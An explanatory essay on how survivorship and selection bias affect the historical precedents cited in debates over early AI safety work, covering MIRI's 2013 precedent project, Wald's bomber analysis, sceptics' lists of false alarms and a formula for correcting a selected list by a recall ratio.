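# Survivorship and selection bias in the historical precedents for early AI safety work

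## Why does the choice of historical cases matter to the debate over early AI safety work?

AI safety research tries to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, and much of it is older than the systems it now deals with. Early AI safety work is the research people did on making advanced AI safe before the kind of system that later mattered existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an article on machines that carry out badly chosen instructions too fast for people to step in. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it stayed docile enough to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* followed in 2001, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in 2016. The retrospective *What just happened?* treats *Concrete Problems* as an early step towards a more empirical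 style of research. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, dates OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to 2020 and ChatGPT to the end of 2022, 62 years after Wiener's article and six years after *Concrete Problems*.

Whether early AI safety work could help is still disputed, partly because the systems that were eventually built differ from the ones people had pictured. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that it was once unclear how anyone would teach an AI human values. Developers then began training models on vast quantities of human writing, and the models absorbed some of those values. One early contributor to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised reasoning agents, commented on *What just happened?* that the field has little connection to the AIs now being developed. The post's author, however, thinks conceptual work of that kind does more for safety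 than the rest.

Because the direct record is so unclear, people on both sides have argued from historical precedents. These are past cases of anticipatory work, meaning research or preparation aimed at a technology or danger before its form is known, cited as evidence about whether such work is useful. The physicist Leó Szilárd's nuclear secrecy is one, and sceptics cite past panics over technologies that proved harmless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends case comparison as a way to find lessons that apply more widely. Whether a lesson does apply more widely depends on how the case was chosen, and most of the cases in this debate are famous because of how they ended.

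### The "too early" objection

The fullest early attempt to state the case against acting early came from inside the field. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to help him build the best version of an objection he meant to answer. The email thread, which Muehlhauser (2013) titled *Can we know what to do about AI?*, starts from a question by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: given our ignorance about AI, how on earth should anyone act on the thought that AIs might not be friendly to humans?

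Aaronson's doubt depended on when AI would arrive. He thought it was probably several centuries away, and said his view of the most pressing tasks would almost certainly change if he saw a real chance of AI within a few decades. Muehlhauser still wanted to address the harder question of how anyone can know now, so far in advance, what to do about AI if it is somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of this century.

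He put the core of the objection as a proposition, P, that it is "very hard to nudge specific distant events in a positive direction" by highly targeted action today. Such action might have no lasting effect, miss its target, or backfire. If P is true, it counts against work like Yudkowsky's mathematical research on friendly AI and favours broad preparation instead. Such preparation would improve the odds of handling any future crisis well, for instance through better decision-making institutions.

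A month later the philosopher Nick Beckstead gave a talk on the same choice, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013). It contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's general capacity to meet challenges of any kind. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* also distinguishes interventions by the number and length of their causal paths. Promoting peace could lower the risk of catastrophe through many long paths, while handing out bed nets saves lives through one short path.

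Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained the objection in terms of what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

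But his essay also supports some early work. Early labour is worth more when it corrects a wrong course, builds skills, or recruits people who will work later. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, so the first stage has to start early. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to him that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each early contribution counts for more. The practical question is therefore how much of the effort should be specific, and when.

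The EA Forum's entry reports that a common argument for broad preparation is its apparently better historical track record, but the passages it quotes in support are thought experiments. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who wants the future to make good use of telephones and would do better to become a teacher than to draft telephone designs. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800, and Gwern Branwen an Englishman of 1500 who devotes his life to studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. These examples illustrate nearsightedness well, but they can't establish a track record because the people in them are imaginary. According to the entry, Ord replies that such distant centuries are misleading in any case, because most of the risk to humanity's survival now comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times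 more money.

### The argument from precedent

Muehlhauser said he was interested in abstract arguments for P and "even more interested in historical data". Either side can argue from such data, roughly as follows.

1. Past efforts to prepare for a technology or danger before anyone knew its form mostly succeeded (or mostly failed).
2. Early AI safety work is an effort of that kind.
3. So early AI safety work will probably succeed (or fail) too.

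Selection bias enters the argument at premise 1, where "mostly" is a claim about a base rate, the share of all efforts of a given kind that succeed. The evidence for that claim is usually a short list of examples. If the compiler chose the examples by how they turned out, then using them to estimate how often such efforts succeed is an error called selection on the outcome. The share of successes on the list reflects the compiler's choices and may be far from the true share.

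Readers saw the problem as soon as the project went public. Sinick's forum post of the same title (2013) listed eleven candidate cases that he and Muehlhauser had brainstormed. One commenter answered that many of the cases were known for their prescience or impact, which made the ratio of success to failure in the set "almost meaningless". Another compared lists of successful predictions to picking out ten coin flips that came up heads and being amazed at the run. The project's side replied that "meaningless" was too strong and that nobody was simply counting successes and failures. That reply is fair, but it means the list cannot support premise 1 by itself.

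Selection could also affect Premise 2, which depends on a reference class, the set of cases with which one compares a new case. Sinick had to decide which cases belonged as suggestions came in. He doubted that asteroid tracking did, because he wanted cases involving more speculation. The siting and fortification of Constantinople seemed to him too long ago to be relevant to planning for AI, though the reader who proposed it thought it perhaps the most successful example in history. Nothing suggests that Sinick was steering the result, and leaving out Constantinople would give his list one fewer success. Still, the reader had presented Constantinople as a success before Sinick judged its relevance, and it is hard to ignore a known outcome when making such a judgment.

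### What a precedent can show

How much damage selection does depends on what someone wants the precedent to prove.

The choice of cases matters little if the claim is only that success is possible. One sound case is enough, and a person looking for it should search among the most likely successes. The 2013 project took its first examples from a paragraph making this kind of claim, which Muehlhauser and a co-author had drafted for an earlier paper. They wrote that "mere mortals have at times managed to reason usefully" about the future on little data, and gave three examples. The examples would establish the point if they held up, but the two writers had no time to check them, so they cut the paragraph. Even a confirmed success would not refute P, the claim that nudging distant events is very hard, because P allows for an occasional success.

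A claim about how often such efforts succeed must account for the failures too, including the dull ones that nobody writes about. Adding more famous successes to the list doesn't correct the bias, because they were selected in the same way. Premise 1 makes this kind of claim, for which a selected list does the most harm.

To claim that an effort worked because it started early, or because its leaders kept it secret, one has to compare it with efforts that lacked that feature and form some view of what would have happened without the effort. A set of only successes doesn't allow that comparison. If every remembered effort had a distinguished scientist at its head, the scientist's distinction may have helped the work, or it may only have helped people remember it. The commenter who dismissed the ratio of successes in Sinick's list thought that systematic differences between its failures and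 its successes could still be interesting. That is right, provided that the list has enough of both and that fame did not affect the selection of failures and successes differently.

We can also learn something about causes from close study of one case. According to Hatz, Ord's 2022 study of the atomic bomb used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against putting off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. If secrets leaked even from Los Alamos, a leading AI developer should expect rivals close behind it and very little time for safety research at the end. This argument works without a base rate of successful preparation, but only if such leaks are typical of large secret projects, which one case cannot show.

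People can be right about a danger without having helped to reduce it. In a post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson conceded that he had failed to see as far ahead as those who had warned about AI, which supports the case for their foresight. But a commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post that credits the field with such foresight, had seen no strong evidence that the field's direct work had reduced the risk. A historical precedent can therefore mislead if readers take a correct forecast as evidence of a useful intervention.

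### Survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

Sometimes the failures are missing before anyone chooses which cases to study. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded, because the others are out of sight. The usual illustration is the statistician Abraham Wald's wartime work, which retellings have embellished considerably. In the popular version, American commanders want to armour their bombers where returning planes have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there never came back.

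In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found eight technical memoranda from around 1943. Five deal with a plane's chances of surviving a given number of hits. Only one deals with the vulnerability of different parts, and none advises the military on armour. Wald's employer, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, generally answered the questions put to it and left the decisions to officers. Casselman grants in a postscript that the legend is partly true. W. Allen Wallis, the group's memoirist, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald worked out methods for estimating which parts were really vulnerable. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces the well-known picture of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who made up the dots around 2005.

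What Wald actually did is more useful here than the legend. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), the published reprint of his memoranda, works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of these, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that only enemy fire brings planes down and that earlier hits do not weaken a plane. Let *q* be the chance of surviving a single hit, and *a*₂ the share of all 400 planes that came back with two hits. A plane survives two hits with probability *q*², so *a*₂/*q*² is the share that would have taken two hits had the bullets been harmless. Doing the same for every number of hits and adding up must give the share of planes hit at all, which is 1 − *a*₀, because every plane without a hit came home:

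*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + *a*₄/*q*⁴ = 1 − *a*₀

The solution is *q* = 0.85, so a hit downs a plane 15% of the time on average. Wald then asks where the 202 holes in the returning planes are. If bullets land evenly, each part should be hit in proportion to its area, so a shortage of holes in one part suggests that planes hit there did not return. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is *q* times the part's share of the holes, divided by its share of the surface.

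| Part | Share of surface | Share of holes in returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, and a hit there is about an eighth as likely to be fatal.

The calculation depends on how many planes set out and how hits are spread across all of them, and neither can be learned from the returning planes alone. Wald explained that if every hole in the returning planes is in one area, the enemy might never hit the rest of the plane, or every hit there might be fatal. The survivors would look the same in both cases. He therefore took the spread of hits from outside the sample, using either what was known about the guns or test firing with dummy bullets.

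Remembered cases of anticipatory work are like the returning planes. To correct for the missing cases, someone would need to know how many efforts were begun and how much more likely a success is to leave a trace than a failure. Even with both figures, an investigator could still select on the outcome by passing over failures that are easy to find in the archives. Muehlhauser and Sinick had neither figure, only a list of the cases that came to mind.

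## Which cases have the two sides chosen, and how did they find them?

MIRI promised in advance to publish the project's whole email exchange, so readers can trace how most of the cases got onto the list. Few other lists of precedents have such a record.

### The list of 2013

The first three cases came from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cut from a draft of *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser pasted it into his opening email in *Can we know what to do about AI?*. Szilárd foresaw how destructive a nuclear chain reaction could be and filed his patent in a way that kept it from the Nazis. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and came within 2°C. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 study of reactor safety anticipated details of the accident at Three Mile Island. The draft cited works from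 1995, 1997 and 2011 for these stories. The writers of those works knew how each story had ended, and had little reason to describe secret patents that turned out not to matter.

Muehlhauser's other early suggestion was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population growth and resource depletion that is reputed to have failed. Sinick looked at it briefly and thought its young authors had been too inexperienced to deserve much weight. Muehlhauser half agreed, and proposed looking for examples that seemed more likely in advance to have succeeded. That is a sensible way to test P, the claim that nudging distant events is very hard, but it also biased the search towards successes.

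Ten days later he sent a batch of further topics, including Asilomar, China's one-child policy and the Green Revolution. Another came from a conversation between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the economist Lant Pritchett, who credited a think tank set up by the Ford Foundation with helping India recover from its 1991 financial crisis. In July Sinick posted eleven potential examples of people who predicted the future ten or more years out and acted on the prediction. The table shows how far he had got with each by September.

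| Approximate date | Entry on the list | What came of it by September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius on climate change | Studied in some depth |
| 1935 | Szilárd's secret patent | Set aside as too easy a prediction |
| 1950–1980 | Efforts to win the Cold War decades later | Set aside as too hard to link to the outcome |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener on the dangers of AI | Studied, but for his views on unemployment |
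| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* | Studied, with a change of verdict |
| 1975 | Rasmussen's reactor safety study | Set aside as too specialised |
| 1975 | Asilomar conference | Hardly begun |
| 1978 | China's one-child policy | Set aside as needing many more hours |
| 1980 | Ford Foundation think tank in India | No source found to check the story |
| Undated | Long-term efforts to produce revolutionary technologies | Not begun |
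| Undated | Long-term computer security research | Not begun |

MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) reported findings on only three of the eleven cases, Arrhenius, Wiener and *The Limits to Growth*. Muehlhauser said the project could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Sinick could read a good deal about those three, but not about the Indian think tank. Pritchett put the think tank's value in the trillions of dollars, and said it had seemed to have no impact for ten years. He knew of no papers on the subject and had heard the story from people involved. Sinick wrote to another researcher and got no answer. If Pritchett was right, one of the most valuable cases on the list dropped out for lack of written sources.

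Wiener was on the list for his 1960 article, which is about as close to early AI safety work as any historical precedent. Sinick found its warning too vague to score, so he looked instead at Wiener's predictions that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable, and judged them naive. A reader who saw only the summary could easily take that judgment as evidence against early warnings about AI.

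On 22 June, Sinick considered his investigation of *The Limits to Growth* complete and had listed reasons to think the project was doomed from the start. By 7 July, he had read most of the book and changed his mind. He now thought that both critics and defenders had misrepresented it, and that it held up well after forty years. Anyone tallying successes and failures in June would have recorded the book's reputation instead of how well it had held up.

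### Which way does fame push?

In the thread under *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the researcher Carl Shulman called the list's success ratio "almost meaningless", though he added that he didn't suppose Sinick was going to count the cases that way. Sinick asked what selection effect Shulman was assuming. Shulman did not reply, and the answer isn't obvious.

Another reader expected the list to overstate success because correct predictions go with better-known issues, which people are more likely to remember. But *The Limits to Growth* was on the list largely because people thought it had been wrong, and readers soon suggested more failures. Beckstead suggested the eugenics movement and William Miller, the American preacher who predicted that Christ would return in 1843. Someone else suggested the naval ram, which every major navy treated as a primary battleship weapon for some thirty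 years although it hardly ever sank an enemy ironclad. Another suggested the bunkers that Albania spent billions building for an invasion that never came.

So spectacular successes and spectacular failures both seem more likely to become famous, and small efforts that changed nothing are the least likely to come to mind. Shulman is still right about the ratio, which depends on how many of each a few well-read people happened to recall in the summer of 2013. We can't say with confidence whether it is too high or too low.

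Some omissions were accidental. Sinick told Beckstead that he and Muehlhauser had talked about CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that he had forgotten to list them. The list therefore left out one of the strongest successes it could have included, the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that restricted CFCs.

The absence of Eric Drexler matters more. Muehlhauser had suggested him as a case in June. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised nanotechnology and also mentioned "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines run out of control. In Muehlhauser's rough account, public alarm made it harder for some researchers to fund harmless work, and they then kept Drexler from having much influence on the US government's nanotechnology programme. Drexler's timelines were wrong too, though Muehlhauser thought his physics still looked good. His warning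 about a hypothetical technology may well have backfired, which makes the case unusually relevant to P. It was not among the eleven, and in September it was still on a list of cases not yet investigated. Nothing suggests that anyone was avoiding it, since the same list included Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, a notorious failure. But the project examined three cases, and a different three could easily have led to a gloomier view.

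### Berger's six features

By 2015 MIRI had picked two cases from the old list to study at length. Katja Grace, a researcher there, wrote 67 pages on Asilomar and 72 on Szilárd. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar and a second *New report* (2015) on Szilárd give much the same reason for the choice: people cited the case as a success, and MIRI wanted to check whether the story was true. Sinick had thought Szilárd's patent a poor example, because a refugee from the Nazis needed little foresight to keep a powerful source of energy away from them, but MIRI studied it anyway because of its reputation.

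Checking the examples people actually use is worthwhile. If they collapse, an argument built on them collapses too. It cannot supply a base rate, though, and Grace had to ask first whether such cases resembled AI safety work at all. Alexander Berger of GiveWell helped with that. He talked with her and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about what made such work look unpromising to him. Afterwards Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, settled on six features:

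- **Novelty:** the predicted event is relatively unlike problems people have seen before.
- **Low scientific concern:** highly credentialed and credible scientists are not very worried.
- **Complex prediction:** the forecast is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
- **Specific solution:** the response is useful only against the predicted problem, and does not add basic research or general capacity.
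- **Low feedback:** people make one attempt, without frequent signs of whether it is working.
- **Early action:** work starts fifteen years or more before the date at which people expect the event.

This was a sceptic's description of AI safety, and it yields a sharper objection than a list of failures does. If hardly any successful effort in history had these six features, AI safety work seems unlikely to succeed. But AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, part of the same project, points out that such successes may be rare either because these efforts usually fail or because people seldom make them. Suppose historians could find only two successes with all six features. The success rate would be two in three if people had made three such efforts, but 2% if they had made a hundred, and only the lower rate should discourage anyone.

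The six features are also a better way to find cases than brainstorming. An investigator can check most of them without knowing how the effort turned out, and so can select cases before judging their success. The features can exclude even a popular example such as Asilomar. By Grace's assessment, Asilomar matches AI safety work on several features, since the threat was fairly new and hard to assess, and the measures taken were aimed mostly at that threat. But eminent biologists led the effort, three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes, and nobody was acting years ahead of the danger they perceived. Asilomar therefore fails on scientific concern and early action, regardless of its results.

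AI Impacts then looked for cases that fit better and described four:

- Szilárd's secret patent of 1934
- his campaign of 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear findings out of print
- the letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939
- H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which imagined nuclear weapons

Even these cases fit imperfectly. The first atomic bomb came eleven years after Szilárd's patent, so his case meets the fifteen-year condition only if he expected it to take longer, and nobody is sure that he did. Wells may not have been trying to reduce a risk.

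A more serious problem is that all four cases concern one weapon, and three concern one man. As evidence about how often such efforts work, they are closer to one observation than to four. Fame isn't one of the six features, yet the search still led to perhaps the most famous technology of the twentieth century. Even a good definition of which cases count doesn't help anyone find the obscure ones.

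### Theoretical precedents for agent design

MIRI also looked to basic science for precedents for its mathematical research, which it called "highly reliable agent design". This research aimed to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way before anyone could build the systems in question. One precedent was Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon explained that a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, and described how a real machine might approximate this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. MIRI drew the lesson that it helps to know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it with less.

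The best-known critique of this research is Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey led work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. He granted that basic science seems to have an "outstanding track record", and himself named Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing, but he doubted that MIRI's research belonged with theirs.

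He therefore looked for narrower precedents, in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped someone fix a problem in a real system or design one that avoided it. He found none. The closest relatives of MIRI's work were AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Neither seemed to have been applicable to real AI, although two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. This was one of several reasons he thought mature research of this kind was unlikely to significantly help people build aligned systems. He put the chance at about 20% if they had little other safety research to draw on, and at about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives.

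Nate Soares of MIRI replied in the comments and accepted much of what Dewey had said about AIXI. He thought AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He pointed instead to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and to modern machine learning's use of Bayesian justifications. As a cautionary precedent, he cited the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That small decision was still a major source of security holes decades later.

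Soares and Dewey disagreed about the reference class, but hardly at all about history. Soares compared MIRI's work with basic theory in general, which has had many impressive successes. Dewey compared it with complete formal descriptions of AI systems, and knew of no successes there. Dewey's class is closer to what MIRI was doing, but the lack of successes may only mean that too few people had tried, a weakness that AI Impacts identified. Dewey acknowledged this, but still thought it more likely that the approach was unpromising.

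Neither of them asked how many basic theories led nowhere. Every theorist they named is famous for a theory that worked. From 1867 Lord Kelvin and other able physicists spent years on the idea that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether, which turned out to be false. Kelvin would still make most lists of great theorists for his thermodynamics. Shannon, moreover, was trying to make a machine play chess, a game whose rules define winning exactly. His success is evidence that theory can come before engineering, but much weaker evidence that people can aim theory at a danger whose form they don't yet know.

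### Lists of false alarms

Sceptics have mostly drawn their cases from past fears about new technology. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen started with Prometheus. He wrote that fire can burn down cities but also became a foundation of civilisation, and that a mythology of fear makes people overlook the benefits of most new technologies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case that year in the Munk Debate, a public debate on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He said that Socrates opposed writing because he thought it would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared printing would cost it control of doctrine, and that the Ottoman Empire banned the press. He added that people once said nobody would be able to breathe on a train going 50 km/h.

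Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and one of LeCun's opponents, argued that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier, and referred the audience to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings of mistaken predictions about new technology.

These lists imply that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the risks of AI. But the lists leave out technologies that proved dangerous, because an archive of mistaken predictions excludes correct warnings by design. People were right to warn about mass transport by airship, certain pesticides, and food additives that turned out to cause cancer. The lists can therefore support only the claim that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to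 be safe. To apply that claim to AI, one would already have to know that AI is safe.

This reply defeats the argument as it stands, because a list made up only of false alarms can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false. But the reply doesn't show that warnings are often right, and perhaps nine in ten are wrong. A list made up only of warnings that proved right, such as those about airships and pesticides, would have the same fault. The sceptics can also make a more modest claim, that widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger because people have been alarmed by harmless things. A handful of sound examples is enough to support it. The claim is a fair answer to anyone who argues that AI must be dangerous because so many people are afraid of it, but most of the case for AI risk rests on other arguments.

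Several of the examples are not clear false alarms. Fire did burn down cities, as Andreessen acknowledges. The Church was right that printing would weaken its control of doctrine. Sinick's notes on Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, include the suggestion that the printing press may have contributed to religious wars. The Ottoman example, as LeCun told it, is about the harm done by banning a technology, which is a reasonable but separate worry. Experience flatly refuted only one of LeCun's examples, the fear that train passengers would suffocate.

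Some technologies became safe because people worked to make them so. Vehicles have firewalls and fire suppression systems because engines kept catching fire and engineers kept working on the problem. Counting the original fear as a false alarm ignores that work. Warnings of human extinction are a different case, because if one came true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Survivors could therefore only ever observe false alarms. This doesn't apply to most items on the lists, which concern lesser harms that people would survive to record.

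Nanotechnology is a better precedent for the sceptics than trains, and Muehlhauser and Sinick left it on the waiting list. In the early 2000s, campaigners warned of nanotechnology arms races and military nanobots, and wanted a single international body to control development. They expected the technology within about ten years, but the engineering proved far harder than they had thought, and the machines they feared have not appeared. Some of these campaigners, including Drexler and Yudkowsky, went on to write about AI. The case resembles AI safety work on most of Berger's six features, while the train case resembles it on hardly any. But the nanotechnology alarm failed because the technology did not arrive. Capable AI has arrived, so sceptics now need cases where a technology arrived without causing the feared harm.

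### Jets before the turbojet

In 2024 LeCun drew a comparison with jet travel that bears directly on the timing of safety work. He wrote that it would have been difficult to make long-haul passenger jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet. Decades of careful engineering and refinement have since made it possible to fly halfway around the world in great safety.

This history is largely right. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two years later, two Comets broke up in the air because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. Investigators worked out the cause, and designers built later airliners differently. Engineers had not prevented the problem, even though jets were already flying.

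Engineers learned from Comet crashes that killed everyone on board, but the rest of the world could still try again. The people most worried about advanced AI think some of its failures would not allow another attempt, which is why Berger's list includes low feedback. LeCun's comparison rests on the disputed assumption that AI will allow repeated attempts.

Selection also affects the comparison, because it uses the passenger jet, which engineers eventually made safe, rather than the hydrogen airship, which they gave up on. In the 1920s, an informed observer could have thought the airship the likelier way to carry passengers across an ocean. Some research was also useful before the turbojet existed. Engineers were testing wings in wind tunnels long before then, and jet designers later used the same methods. LeCun's example is therefore good evidence against drafting detailed safety rules for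 a machine nobody can yet describe, but weak evidence against early work on general principles. This makes it quite consistent with Ord's point about nearsightedness.

### Precedents in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent argument is about whether governments can hold a technology back, so the cases have changed. An interview with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, on the podcast Clearer Thinking discusses nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the genetic engineering of human embryos as lessons in restraint and its limits. The selection includes a partial failure, since several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them, but restraint achieved something visible in all four cases. A fuller set would include bans that failed outright, such as the medieval Church's attempt to stop Christians from using crossbows on one another.

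*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took some of its cases from tobacco and fossil fuels, industries that knew of harms and played them down. Those histories show why a government might want companies to disclose what they know. But legislators can't use them to estimate how often a new industry hides a serious danger, because they come from industries that turned out to be harmful. The clippings in the Pessimists Archive can't support that estimate either, since they concern technologies that turned out to be largely harmless.

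On the sceptical side, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and they expect AI to change the economy about as gradually. Their precedent has an advantage over the panic lists because it identifies a mechanism, the slow redesign of workplaces, that researchers can also look for with AI. Determining whether electricity's pace was typical would require studying technologies that changed the economy quickly as well as those that changed it slowly.

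The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has used Asilomar as a model. In 2017 it brought invited experts to the same conference centre to agree on principles for AI. In 2023 it called for a temporary pause in training the most powerful systems, much as the biologists had paused some of their experiments in 1974. Each imitation makes Asilomar more likely to come to mind when somebody next lists precedents.

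## How far can a selected list of cases mislead?

The gap between the share of successes on a remembered list and the true share depends on the recall ratio, *k*, which is how many times more likely people are to remember a successful effort than a failed one. Anyone who knows *k* can correct the listed share with one line of arithmetic.

### The recall ratio

Suppose that *N* efforts took place and a share *p* of them succeeded. People remember a fraction *r* of the failures and a fraction *kr* of the successes. The remembered list then has *Npkr* successes and *N*(1 − *p*)*r* failures. If *o* is the share of successes on the list, dividing the first number by the second gives the odds:

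*o*/(1 − *o*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The odds of success on the list are *k* times the true odds. Solving for the true rate gives:

*p* = *o* / (*o* + *k*(1 − *o*))

The result no longer depends on *N* or *r*. Wald needed to know how many planes had set out, but someone who wants only the success rate needs to know how unevenly successes and failures were forgotten, not how many efforts were forgotten in total.

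Take a hypothetical list of ten cases, six of them successes.

| Recall ratio (*k*) | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (people remember failures better) | 75% |
| 1 (people remember both equally) | 60% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 7% |

This goes a long way towards settling the dispute between Shulman and Sinick under *Can we know what to do about AI?*. The selection effect that Sinick asked about is in effect *k*, and the list's success ratio is uninformative only to the extent that *k* is unknown. If we were sure that *k* lay between 1 and 2, we could infer from the hypothetical list that the true rate was between 43% and 60%. If we could only place *k* between 0.5 and 20, the range would be 7% to 75%, which few people would have doubted without the list.

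The formula also gives the *k* needed for an assumed success rate. A sceptic who thinks that one such effort in ten succeeds can accept the list without changing their mind if they believe people are 13.5 times more likely to remember a success than a failure. If they think the rate is one in a hundred, they need a *k* of about 150. A value that high is hard to believe for large public programmes, which leave records even when they fail, but it isn't absurd for a scientist's private plan that came to nothing.

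Ten cases is also a very small sample. Even if *k* were 1 and the ten were drawn at random, six successes would be compatible with any true success rate from 26% to 88% at the 95% confidence level. If *k* were 5, the range would be 7% to 59%.

The formula doesn't help with one-sided lists. If a list has no failures, there is nothing to scale up, so the formula gives 100% for every value of *k*. Every warning in the Pessimists Archive is a false alarm, so the share of correct warnings is always 0%.

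### Estimates from published research

In medicine, researchers can sometimes look up the missing failures. Drug companies must register every trial they intend to use to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the agency has records of trials that no journal published. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) used those records to follow 105 antidepressant trials. The FDA had judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the 53 positive trials and 25 of the others, so *k* is about 2. A reader of the journals would have found 68% of the trials positive. The formula corrects this to the true 50%, as it must when *k* comes from the same records, but such records are hard to get.

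The study also found a problem that *k* can't fix. Ten of the 25 published negative trials were reported as positive, because their authors had left out unfavourable results or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. A reader who relied on the journals would count 62 positive trials out of 77, and applying the correct *k* would lower the share only to 67%. A list of precedents can go wrong in the same way if its compiler records each case's reputation, as Sinick nearly did with *The Limits to Growth*.

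Positive trials also received about three times as many citations as negative ones, an average of 92 compared with 32. Someone who finds trials by following references faces both biases, and if the biases simply multiply, *k* is about 6. Most people find historical precedents in a similar way, by reading someone who cites them.

No agency keeps a register of failed attempts to prepare for the future. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives two methods for estimating how much likelier journals are to print strong results than weak ones, without a register of unpublished studies. The first uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment on new subjects. If journals printed everything, a strong result followed by a weak replication would be as common as the reverse, so any imbalance shows how much journals favor strong results.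 The second uses only published studies, and checks whether the imprecise ones look like noisier versions of the precise ones, as they should if nobody has selected them.

Estimates of publication bias varied widely by field. In experimental economics and psychology, journals were over 30 times more likely to publish a statistically significant result than an insignificant one. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about three times more likely to appear than studies with insignificant results. In research on treating children for intestinal worms, the bias seemed to favor insignificant results, though the data were too noisy to rule out no bias. If successes were 30 times more likely than failures to be included in a list of cases, a list with six successes in ten would imply a true success rate of 5%. If they were three times more likely, the true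 rate would be 33%.

Neither method works for historical precedents, because nobody can repeat an event like Asilomar with different participants. A statistically significant result also differs from a successful effort. The estimates show that *k* can differ at least tenfold between neighbouring fields, so it is risky to apply one field's value to the precedents.

Failures seem to get less attention outside research too. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) reports that the public knows of one species extinction in three, and that for every five weapons airport security misses, people think it misses one. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes the team's search of some 2.4 million news articles, which found that failures were underreported relative to how often they occurred. But the pattern weakened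 or reversed where people had begun to talk openly about a problem, as they did about sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement. Notorious failures such as the naval ram may be similar, with a *k* below 1.

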